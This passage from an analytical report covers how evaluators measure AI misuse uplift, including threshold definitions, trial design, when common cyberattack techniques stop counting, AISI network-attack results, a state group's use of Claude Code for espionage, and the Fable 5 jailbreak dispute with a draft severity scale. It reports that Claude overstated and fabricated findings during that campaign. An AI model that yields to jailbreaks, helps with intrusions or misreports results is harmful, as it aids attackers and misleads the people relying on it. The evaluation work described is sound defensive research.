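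OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, subject to conditions that include publicly acknowledging the change. Such a release doesn't change the 2021 comparison, but it can change how OpenAI responds to the result.

Vaccaro and colleagues quote shorter commitments from two other developers. Anthropic commits to identifying models that could "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google commits to tracking help with "high impact cyber attacks". Neither phrase by itself specifies a date or a comparison group, so evaluators have to choose both. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that the companies use different tasks, criteria and reporting practices, so their results can't be compared.

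In Meta's 2025 framework, the highest risk level applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. This is a demanding standard because "uniquely" implies a comparison with everything else available, including other models. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria for tracking a risk, including the net-new criterion.

### Thresholds that name novelty

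A threshold can also require that the model help with something new. The baseline is then everything that people already know how to do.

Anthropic uses this approach to set two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for non-novel weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Both findings can be true because a model can make experts faster at known work without enabling them to create a new kind of weapon. An evaluator who reported only the CB-2 result would leave out the help with known methods.

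OpenAI draws a similar line between High capabilities, which significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capabilities, which open a route "with no ready precedent". In biology, a model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis process for a regulated threat without human intervention. A regulated threat may be decades old, so a model can become Critical by automating a mature technique.

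The Critical level for cybersecurity also has two routes. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The zero-day route requires new vulnerabilities but not new techniques, so a model might satisfy it with an old method, provided the targets were hardened enough. OpenAI says it is concerned about novel operations because they are "unpredictable and scarce", which leaves defenders little to prepare from.

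In September 2026 OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find zero-days in many well-defended systems and write exploits for them without step-by-step human guidance, given suitable tools and access. That description matches the zero-day route to that designation but does not establish that Astra invents new strategies, so evaluators should not cite the designation as evidence that it does.

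Cheaper conventional tools can't make a novelty threshold obsolete, because they don't offer the novel technique. But like any other baseline, the threshold needs a date. A strategy that was novel when a model devised it in March may be in a public toolkit by October. A zero-day stops being one as soon as the people who can fix it know about it, so a model that exploits it the following week is using a known flaw.

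Novelty also depends on whose knowledge the evaluator counts. OpenAI notes that much of the information needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. If a model worked out part of a secret design, the result would be new to the public but already known to several governments. Public knowledge is the sensible reference for a threshold about non-state attackers, but only someone with access to the secrets could recognise that the model had worked one out.

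Trials are little help in testing for novel weapons, because volunteers cannot safely be asked to make one. Evaluators have to combine tests of component skills with expert judgement. OpenAI says that some of its tests can rule out a capability but not prove it, and that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. It did this with Astra in August, applying its strictest security safeguards while the evidence was still preliminary.

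### How trials build a baseline

For known tasks, evaluators can measure the baseline directly by recruiting people who resemble the attacker, randomly assigning them to work with or without the model, and comparing how many succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the model alone. If the model does as well by itself as people do with its help, those people are only passing on its answers, and a trial of their skill reveals little about the danger.

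In a trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices laboratory tasks in biology. Some had AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the laboratory workflow, which was the primary outcome, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have removed almost the whole gap.

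The group with the models did slightly worse, with a ratio of 0.79 between the groups, but with only nine successes in total, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of roughly 0.2 to 2.8. The trial is good evidence against a fivefold increase in novices' success with those models, but it leaves open whether the models made success less likely, had no effect or doubled it.

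After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the separate tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was roughly 0.7 to 2.6, which includes no effect, and choosing an analysis after collecting the data gives researchers more freedom to find a pattern. Still, small gains could compound. If an operation had three independent steps and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole operation would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Real steps are rarely independent, since a careful person tends to do well at all of them, but the trial was too small to exclude a gain of that size.

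Vaccaro and colleagues suggest choosing a sample large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If 6.6% of the control group succeeds, the usual approximation gives about 53 people in each group to detect a fivefold increase and about 530 in each to detect a doubling. Few studies are that large. Among the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median had 110 participants and only three had more than 1,000.

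A small study that finds no significant difference does not show that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which evaluators state in advance the largest uplift they would accept, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. By that method, the result from Hong and colleagues could support a claim that uplift was below fivefold, but not below twofold.

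The control group in such a trial also does not match OpenAI's 2021 baseline, because someone searching the internet in 2025 could find research and instructions published since 2021. For most tasks, this makes the control group stronger than a 2021 novice, so a clear gain over it is evidence of at least as large a gain over the tools of 2021. But a null result cannot show that a model falls below OpenAI's threshold, since the model may add little to what a novice can do with today's internet and still add a lot to what a novice could do in 2021.

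### When ordinary search contains AI

"Internet only" can cover search engines, scientific papers, manuals, videos, forums and ordinary software. Paskov and colleagues found that practice varies widely, with some studies allowing only basic search or non-AI tools and others giving the control group alternative software or access to human experts. A control group that can consult a virologist sets a much higher standard than one that can only search, and readers cannot tell from the uplift figure alone which kind of group the researchers used.

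The label became less clear when search engines began to show AI-written answers above their links. If evaluators block those answers, the control group has only conventional tools, but fewer people now work that way. If they allow them, the group gets some help from another model, and the amount depends on what each person types. Evaluators who have chosen conventional tools as the baseline should block the answers and check that the block works. Those who have chosen a baseline that includes other models should give the whole control group a named chatbot, because a determined attacker would use more than occasional search summaries.

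Participants may also break the rules. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that cheating is a bigger problem here than in a drug trial, where people in the control group probably cannot get hold of the drug. Anyone with a telephone can open a chatbot. If a share c of the control group secretly uses a model as helpful as the one under test, and these people are otherwise typical, then

measured difference = (1 − c) × true difference

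If the true difference is 20 points and 30% of the control group cheats, the measured difference would be 14 points. This error makes the model look less dangerous, so evaluators who test for misuse should be especially careful about it.

Researchers in the interviews suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking sites on the network, keeping the two groups apart and paying people in ways that reward compliance. They also suggested letting participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they had used AI, so that the researchers can exclude their data. But people who cheat may be the most resourceful members of the group, or the ones who were struggling, so removing them leaves two groups that are no longer comparable. It is safer to publish the result both with and without their data.

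### What else can distort the comparison

The group with the model can be as hard to define as the control group. A researcher planning a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that a publicly available model began refusing more requests while the team was still designing the experiment. If a developer changes the model halfway through a three-month trial, early and late participants use different versions. Evaluators can avoid this by getting the developer to keep one version available and unchanged until the trial ends. Researchers also cannot easily hide from participants whether they have AI, so participants' confidence in it may affect how hard they work. The people who grade the results don't need to know which participants had AI, so researchers can hide it from them.

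Skill with AI also matters. Another interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. A trial of inexperienced users therefore measures what they can do now, while a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what they will be able to do for as long as it is in service. Evaluators can come closer to measuring this by training participants beforehand and reporting results separately by experience. Vaccaro and colleagues add that evaluators should, where possible, vary other conditions that could raise uplift, such as access to tools and repeated practice.

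Researchers can rarely recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals whose motives differ. They also have to restrict the task to one route. If a biology expert finds that a model gives no help with one way of producing a biological agent, the model might still help with another, so the published conclusion should name the route tested. Paskov and colleagues report complaints that developers' accounts often omit basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week.

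By the time a large trial is complete, newer models have usually replaced the ones it tested. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using earlier trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with a regression of the form

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where B₁ to Bₙ are the scores on n public benchmarks and each β is the change in uplift that goes with a one-point change in that score. Developers could then reserve new trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set level. The method needs a fair number of comparable trials, which do not yet exist for most dangerous tasks.

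The prediction also depends on the baseline used in the underlying trials. If those trials compared people using AI with people using the internet of 2025, the formula predicts uplift over the internet of 2025, however recent the new model is. To update the baseline, an evaluator can have a new control group do the original tasks with current tools. This takes fewer participants than a full trial, but the new group must be similar enough to the old one that a change in the success rate reflects the tools rather than the people.

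## Deciding when a common technique stops counting as uplift

An evaluator scores a model's help with a technique as zero uplift when the attacker could already do the same thing without the model. Without this rule, every model that can explain an old scam would count as dangerous. Developers would then have to block help that anyone can find elsewhere, and would turn away defenders who ask about the attacks they see every week. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks applies the same reasoning to a model's help with the Log4Shell vulnerability.

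The reasoning is sound if the attacker can do the same thing without the model, but evaluators often have evidence only that the technique is public. An attacker may know of a technique but be unable to make it work, or may manage it once at great expense when a model would let them do it a hundred times.

Models that can do the same task can differ widely in cost. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An evaluator who had retired those tasks once Opus 4.5 could do them would have missed a roughly 45-fold drop in price. An attacker's savings could differ, because the figures use the developers' advertised prices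 and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers.

### Five conditions for retiring a technique

An evaluator can test the claim that an attacker "can already do it" with five questions, and stop counting the technique as uplift only if the answer to all of them is yes. This combination of questions is new and nobody has yet tried it in practice, but the individual questions are less new. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) proposes similar measures of time, success, skill and scalability for Google DeepMind's evaluations.

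| Condition | Question about the attacker without the model |
|---|---|
| Access | Can they carry out the technique today, with the skills and tools they have? |
| Cost | Is the money and labour the model would save too small to change their plans? |
| Reliability | Would they succeed nearly as often? |
| Speed | Would they still finish before the target's owner fixes the flaw or responds? |
| Scale | Could they attack as many targets as they would with the model? |

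The evaluator has to define "nearly as often" with a number, such as within 5 percentage points, before seeing the results. If nobody knows the answer to a question, the technique should stay in the count. The answers apply only to the attacker, type of target, baseline and date that the evaluator has named.

When a technique is retired, help with that technique on its own should stop counting as uplift. If the technique is one step in a longer attack, the evaluator should still test the whole attack, since a model may help a lot by joining steps that are each easy.

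### One technique, two attackers

Free tools automate much of SQL injection, the old technique of typing database commands into a web form. Rodriguez and colleagues still list several parts that slow attackers down, including finding a vulnerable field and getting past the filters that protect many sites. In an invented example, a novice and a group of five experts use SQL injection to copy customer records from small companies. Each person works 40 hours a week.

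| | Novice without the model | Novice with it | Experts without the model | Experts with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can use the technique | Can run the free tool but not interpret the results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labour per site | 30 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | Half an hour |
| Success rate | 5% | 30% | 80% | 82% |
| Time to finish one site | Four days | Same day | Same day | Same day |
| Sites attempted per week | 1 | 13 | 33 | 400 |

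The technique clearly still counts as uplift for the novice. The model makes success six times as likely and cuts the labour by 90%, even though the technique is public and the tool is free.

The answer for the experts depends on their goal. If they are after one particular company, the model raises their chance of success by 2 points and saves five and a half hours, which would hardly change their plans, so an evaluator can retire the technique for that case. If they want records from as many companies as possible, the model raises their weekly successes from about 27 to 328, so the technique fails the conditions for cost and scale. The success rate alone would not show this twelvefold increase.

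### Common tools in an espionage campaign

A real campaign suggests that automation can matter even when almost every tool is familiar. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

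The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote its own code to connect them to Claude. An evaluator with a list of techniques that no longer count as uplift could have excluded most of the operation, yet Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, often against several targets at once. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

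In one sequence, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its work. If a specialist would have needed as long as Claude did, the human labour fell by a factor of at least six.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this account:

- Anthropic published no technical indicators, the traces that would let other defenders look for the same attacker and check the story. It also named no victims.
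- It did not explain how it calculated the 80 to 90%. In its two timed examples, people contributed between about 1% and 14% of the total time, so the estimate of 10 to 20% for human effort must include other work or use a different measure.
- It treated the pace of several operations per second as proof that Claude worked autonomously. Ordinary scanning software also works faster than any person, so the pace is better evidence of automation than of how much judgement Claude exercised.
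- Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting stolen passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its claims, which used up some of the labour they had saved.

The account also has no comparison group. A well-resourced state group might have broken into the same organisations without AI by using more people. The campaign is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can reduce the labour needed for a familiar kind of attack, but it does not show that the attackers succeeded more often than they would have without AI.

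A simpler case from the same year is LameHug, malware that Ukraine's national response team reported in July 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* quotes Gianpaolo Russo, a MITRE engineer, calling the operation "fairly primitive". Its operators scripted all the control and used an open-weight model only to turn plain-language instructions into commands. But the software fetched those commands from the model as it ran, so a scan of the file would have found no malicious code. Russo expects a larger change when attackers no longer have to direct each operation themselves, because human attention limits how many targets they can handle.

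### AISI's 32-step network attack

A controlled test avoids some of the uncertainty about GTG-1002. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. Taking over the whole network takes 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run in April 2026, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave new results in May. The most recent figures come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published in July and updated in August.

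| Reported in 2026 | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| July–August | The two best closed models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| July–August | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 1 of 10 |

The attack seems to depend mostly on known techniques. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a model that starts without login details, finds vulnerabilities, steals credentials and moves from machine to machine. These are all standard activities in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The experts who built the network also included a working route through it, so a model can finish without inventing anything. However, AISI's posts do not grade the maturity of each step, and a technique the designers knew may still be rare among attackers.

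A chain of familiar steps can still be hard to complete. If the steps are independent and a model completes each with probability q, it completes all 32 with probability q³². At 93% per step, a model finishes about 10% of its runs, compared with about 72% at 99% per step. Real models can retry a step, and one mistake may cause others, so these figures are not estimates for AISI's models. But an evaluator who had retired every step would score both models at zero, and one who tested the steps separately could see little difference between 93% and 99%.

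The results also show why an evaluator should not retire the whole attack just because an open-weight model has completed it. With Kimi K3 as the baseline, p₀ is 10%, while the best closed model has a p₁ of 70%. Ten runs per model give only rough estimates, but the gap is too large to ignore. On an unmonitored network, an attacker could make up for Kimi K3's low success rate by retrying, since 22 independent attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. The early failures might alert the defenders if the network is monitored.

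AISI's test, The Last Ones, has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model starts inside the network. AISI also did not compare people with and without a model. The test therefore shows that models can automate a long, familiar attack on a weak network, but not how much they would help a particular attacker.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder network, with stronger security and no planted route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, but no login details.

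According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the two successful models did their own security research and devised new techniques when they got stuck, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. A list of known techniques, retired or not, would miss this kind of help. But specialists may already know a technique that a model devises, so an evaluator should look for earlier examples before calling it novel.

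### Which stages a model makes cheaper

Google DeepMind's framework estimates how much a model would reduce the cost of each stage of an attack, whether or not the techniques are new. Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to measuring inflation. They propose tracking the price of a basket of typical cyberattacks, as a statistician tracks the price of a basket of goods.

Researchers studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks, along with records of other incidents, and chose seven common types of attack. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take the most effort. An evaluator tests how much the model reduces the time and skill required at each bottleneck, then combines the results into a score for the model.

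To check the bottlenecks, ten security experts at Google estimated the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks without AI. For each stage, they estimated how many days of work a typical Google expert would need, plus any direct expenses. Rodriguez and colleagues priced the labour at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

| Stage | Average share of the cost |
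|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious software) | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 18% |
| Exploitation | 10% |
| Delivery | 8% |
| Command and control (directing the software remotely) | 6% |
| Installation | 3% |

These shares show how much a model's help with one stage could matter. If a stage accounts for a share s of the cost and a model makes it k times cheaper, then

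remaining cost = 1 − s × (1 − 1 / k)

If a model made weaponization ten times cheaper, the total cost of an attack would fall to 68% of the original. The same improvement in installation would only reduce it to 97%, even if the model's method were new. Making both weaponization and reconnaissance ten times cheaper would halve the cost of the attack, even if the model used only familiar techniques.

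Cost also determines which attacks are worth attempting. Suppose a well-known scam succeeds once in 100 attempts and brings in $5,000 when it does, so an attempt earns $50 on average. If each attempt takes $80 of labour, a criminal who already knows the technique would lose money by using it. If a model reduces that cost to $5, the same criminal can expect a profit of $45,000 from a thousand attempts.

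The calculation leaves out attackers who cannot complete a stage at all. If a novice cannot write working malware, a model that writes it lets them complete a stage they otherwise could not, and a percentage saving understates that change. The shares are expert estimates for 13 unusually damaging attacks, so they may not apply to ordinary fraud.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the method by giving 50 unpublished challenges to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11. They used the success rates to judge where attackers' costs might fall, but did not measure the savings directly. They concluded that current AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale, without enabling breakthroughs. That conclusion was fair for a model that solved only one of the 12 hard challenges, but AISI's Zero Energy results mean that a 2026 evaluator can no longer assume it holds. The method still applies,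 because a model that devises new techniques may also make old ones cheaper.

### What defenders learn

Defenders also know common techniques. They can patch the flaws an old attack depends on and set alarms for the tools it uses, so a model's help with it may achieve little against a well-run network. An evaluator who tests mature techniques only on undefended machines may therefore overstate the danger.

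There is some evidence that defences still hold models back. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI systems on realistic networks and found that the systems could alter an attack to get past a machine's defences. But they left warning signs, struggled with long attacks and varied a lot between runs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a similar judgement from March 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that attacks by models at the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

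The models succeeded even though Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines. But Zero Energy had no security team to respond, and its software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, did not take the result as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

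Defenders can use the same models. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses: strengthening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. *When AI leaves the lab*, an account of trials by UK government teams, found that models worked best on narrow tasks within a structured process, with a human expert checking anything important. Such work could make old attacks fail sooner, but only in organisations that do it. Many attackers will look for organisations that take months to fix vulnerabilities, rather than the hours Haigh advises.

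For this reason, an evaluator should measure reliability separately for patched and unpatched targets, and monitored and unmonitored ones. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest judging a defence by the extra resources it forces an attacker who uses AI to spend. For instance, an alarm that makes the attacker start again may double the resources an attack requires without stopping it completely.

### Counting a retired technique again

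Better defences can also bring back uplift that had disappeared. In the earlier example of the web server, a free program succeeded 38% of the time and the model 40%, so an evaluator could have retired the technique for attackers who had the program. Suppose that the server's makers then release a patch that stops the program from working on most machines:

| | Free program | Model | Model's addition |
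|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 38% | 40% | 2 points |
| After the patch, if the model repeats the old attack | 3% | 4% | 1 point |
| After the patch, if the model adapts the attack | 3% | 25% | 22 points |

If the model adapts to the patch, everyone is still safer, because even attackers who use the model succeed less often than before. But the model now gives them help that the free program does not, so the evaluator should count the technique as uplift again.

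Other changes can have the same effect even if defences stay the same. A developer may withdraw or repair the model that gave attackers the technique. A new model may do the same work for a fiftieth of the price, or run the technique against hundreds of targets without supervision, so the cost or scale condition no longer holds. The evaluator may also become concerned about a different kind of attacker. If a technique was retired for state intelligence services, the evaluator needs to reassess it before applying the result to amateurs.

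These changes can happen quickly. AISI's first report of a complete run on The Last Ones and its report on Zero Energy were less than eight months apart, so a yearly review could miss an important change. An evaluator should ask the five questions again for each major new model and whenever a patch or a withdrawn tool changes what attackers can use. It also helps to keep a few retired techniques in every test and record their cost, speed and success rate. If a model performs one of them far more cheaply than its predecessors did, the evaluator has a reason to recheck the other retired techniques.

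## Rating a newly reported jailbreak

When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer may have only days or hours to judge how much harm it could do, while an uplift trial can take months. The report may consist of a description, a few of the model's answers and the reporter's word. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one reported jailbreak was, and two models went offline worldwide.

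### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic, government bodies, outside organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

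Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a US think tank, notes that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

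CNAS reports that the administration justified the order by saying a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. CNAS adds two details that Anthropic's account leaves out. Researchers at several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model too, and the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. web-9ja's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Just Got Killed by Export Controls*, a post that relies on other outlets, quotes the Trump adviser David Sacks as saying that Anthropic "refused" to fix it. At the time, Anthropic described it as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", supported only by "verbal evidence".

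Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only requests in the company's safety margin, which are probably innocent.

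Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The law firm Steptoe reports that Anthropic agreed to look for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Because both the safeguards and the terms had changed, lifting the controls does not show that the government agreed with Anthropic's view of the jailbreak.

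### What the comparison with weaker models can show

Anthropic had a strong interest in finding that the jailbreak was minor, because its best public model was offline. It also chose the comparison models, ran the tests and published the result. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is a second-hand account of CAISI's judgement, which concerns the safeguards in general, not the harm this bypass could do.

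Some outside commentators agreed with Anthropic. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* called the jailbreak "minor" at most, though Techzine admitted knowing very little about the specifics. Techzine also drew on Anthropic's tests, so its opinion is not independent evidence. FAR.AI's independent search in the summer of 2026 found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but that does not resolve the dispute, which was about a narrow jailbreak.

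If Anthropic's results are accurate, the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. The results don't show how much more an attacker could have obtained with the same technique. Amazon's researchers may have tried it only on easy flaws, and not on the hard ones that the underlying model can find but weaker models can't. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no unique capabilities, but its post describes no test on harder targets.

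A flaw is also easier to find once somebody else has found it. A model given the right file has less code to search than one given the whole program. Anthropic does not say how much code each model received, how many attempts it had, or whether the weaker models answered with their own safeguards in place.

An evaluator could address most of these gaps by testing every model on 20 undisclosed flaws of varying difficulty, with the same code, instructions and number of attempts. Suppose Fable 5, with the bypass, finds 14 of them. Anthropic's conclusion is well supported if the best freely available model finds 13, but if that model finds only 5, the original report understated what the bypass could do.

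### How the draft severity scale works

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of a common scale for jailbreak severity. It began to draft one with Microsoft, Google, other partners and Amazon, which had reported the jailbreak that prompted the work. Anthropic published an early version of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale when Fable 5 returned. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with low, medium and high in between. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

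The rater starts with capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools such as scanners and public exploit software. The top score is 4, for a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable answers lower the score. If a model lists 50 suspected vulnerabilities and only three are real, picking out the three takes the same expertise the model was supposed to supply. If the capability gain is zero, the rater stops and rates the finding CJS-0.

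The next axis, breadth, measures how many targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero. A broad one lets an attacker repeat the attack on many targets and is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step operation.

Ease of weaponization measures how much effort and skill someone who already has the instructions needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. It therefore resembles reproduction effort, not the expert hours spent developing the jailbreak. The Spanish security blog El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) interprets it as whether someone could build the jailbreak into a tool that works consistently. Users of such a tool need hardly any skill with language models.

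The last axis, discoverability, is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intermediate score for techniques that a standard red-team effort would find. A jailbreak scores zero if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

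Under the draft's wording, a technique gets a full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, but zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A jailbreak can meet both conditions, for example when anyone might find it in an afternoon but the only person known to have done so is a trusted reporter who keeps quiet. The full score makes more sense in that case, because one person's silence does not stop others from finding the jailbreak.

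The rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers may then raise the level, for example because:

- the model has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software;
- the developer has no way to fix the jailbreak soon;
- the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other unfixed problems.

They may never lower it. Mitchell's examples from the two ends of the scale are a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) and help with a harmless SQL injection exercise from common tutorials (CJS-0).

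The ban on lowering a level makes it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing result after the scoring, but it offers little protection against a biased score for capability gain. A developer that wants a CJS-0 can reach it without overriding the total by concluding that other tools provide the same capability, which is roughly what Anthropic concluded about Amazon's report.

The draft also leaves open whether reviewers may raise the rating of a finding that stopped at zero. They should be able to, at least when the finding combines with another problem. For example, one jailbreak might reveal only public information and another might carry out only attacks that the user has specified in detail, but the two together might produce a working attack.

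### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. *Log4shell*, a paper on its effects, notes that it received a CVSS score of 10, the highest possible.

Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds the Log4Shell flaw, and rates the jailbreak in three entries. For the two set in December 2021, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. In the third, a present-day model does the same, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

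A CJS-0 rating means only that the jailbreak adds nothing to the danger the flaw already poses. The CVSS score of 10 still describes what an attacker could do to a server that nobody has patched since 2021.

The example skips the years between the two dates, when rating would have been hardest. In the first days after disclosure, only some attackers would have had a working scanner, so the capability gain depended on which attacker the rater had in mind. The zero also applies only to finding the flaw. If the jailbroken model could break into thousands of unpatched servers without supervision, the rater would have to score that separately, because a scanner only detects the flaw.

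Anthropic's filters separate the two tasks similarly. They aim to block the automatic writing of exploits, but they aim to block vulnerability finding only when other widely available models could not easily find the same flaws, because defenders also need to find flaws to fix them. What Fable 5 should refuse therefore changes as other models improve. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says more generally that today's advanced capability may become commonplace defensive practice. A jailbreak report should state which version of the filters the reporter got past and on what date, because otherwise a later reader may not be able to tell whether the developer still means to block that request.

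### A jailbreak that spreads while its results become common

The Log4Shell example changes only one axis, but in practice a jailbreak can spread while other tools catch up with what it unlocks. In a hypothetical case, a jailbreak gets a coding model to find a type of web server flaw that other tools miss. The figures below assume a score from 0 to 4 on every axis and are not Anthropic's point values.

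| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: a researcher reports it in confidence | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| March: someone posts it on a public forum | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| June: a free model finds most of the same flaws | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| September: every scanner finds them all | 0 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | CJS-0 |

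Between January and June, discoverability rises by four points and capability gain falls by two, so the total rises even though each attacker who uses the jailbreak gains much less from it. When capability gain then loses its last point, the rating drops from 10 points to zero.

An evaluator who saw only the totals would not know that two large changes partly cancelled out in June. The changes also call for different responses. After the March leak, the developer has to block the jailbreak quickly. By September, blocking it does little to stop attackers, and an extra filter might hinder people trying to repair their own servers.

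### Whether the scores should be added

Software security ratings often add up points. *Security risk levels defined*, the scale for the web publishing system Drupal, combines six metrics into a total of up to 25 and divides the totals into bands. But a high score on one metric can make up for a low score on another, so a jailbreak rated this way could score high because it is well publicized, even if it isn't very dangerous.

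Whether it does depends on what a point means. The extra harm from a jailbreak is roughly a product:

H = N × w × b × g

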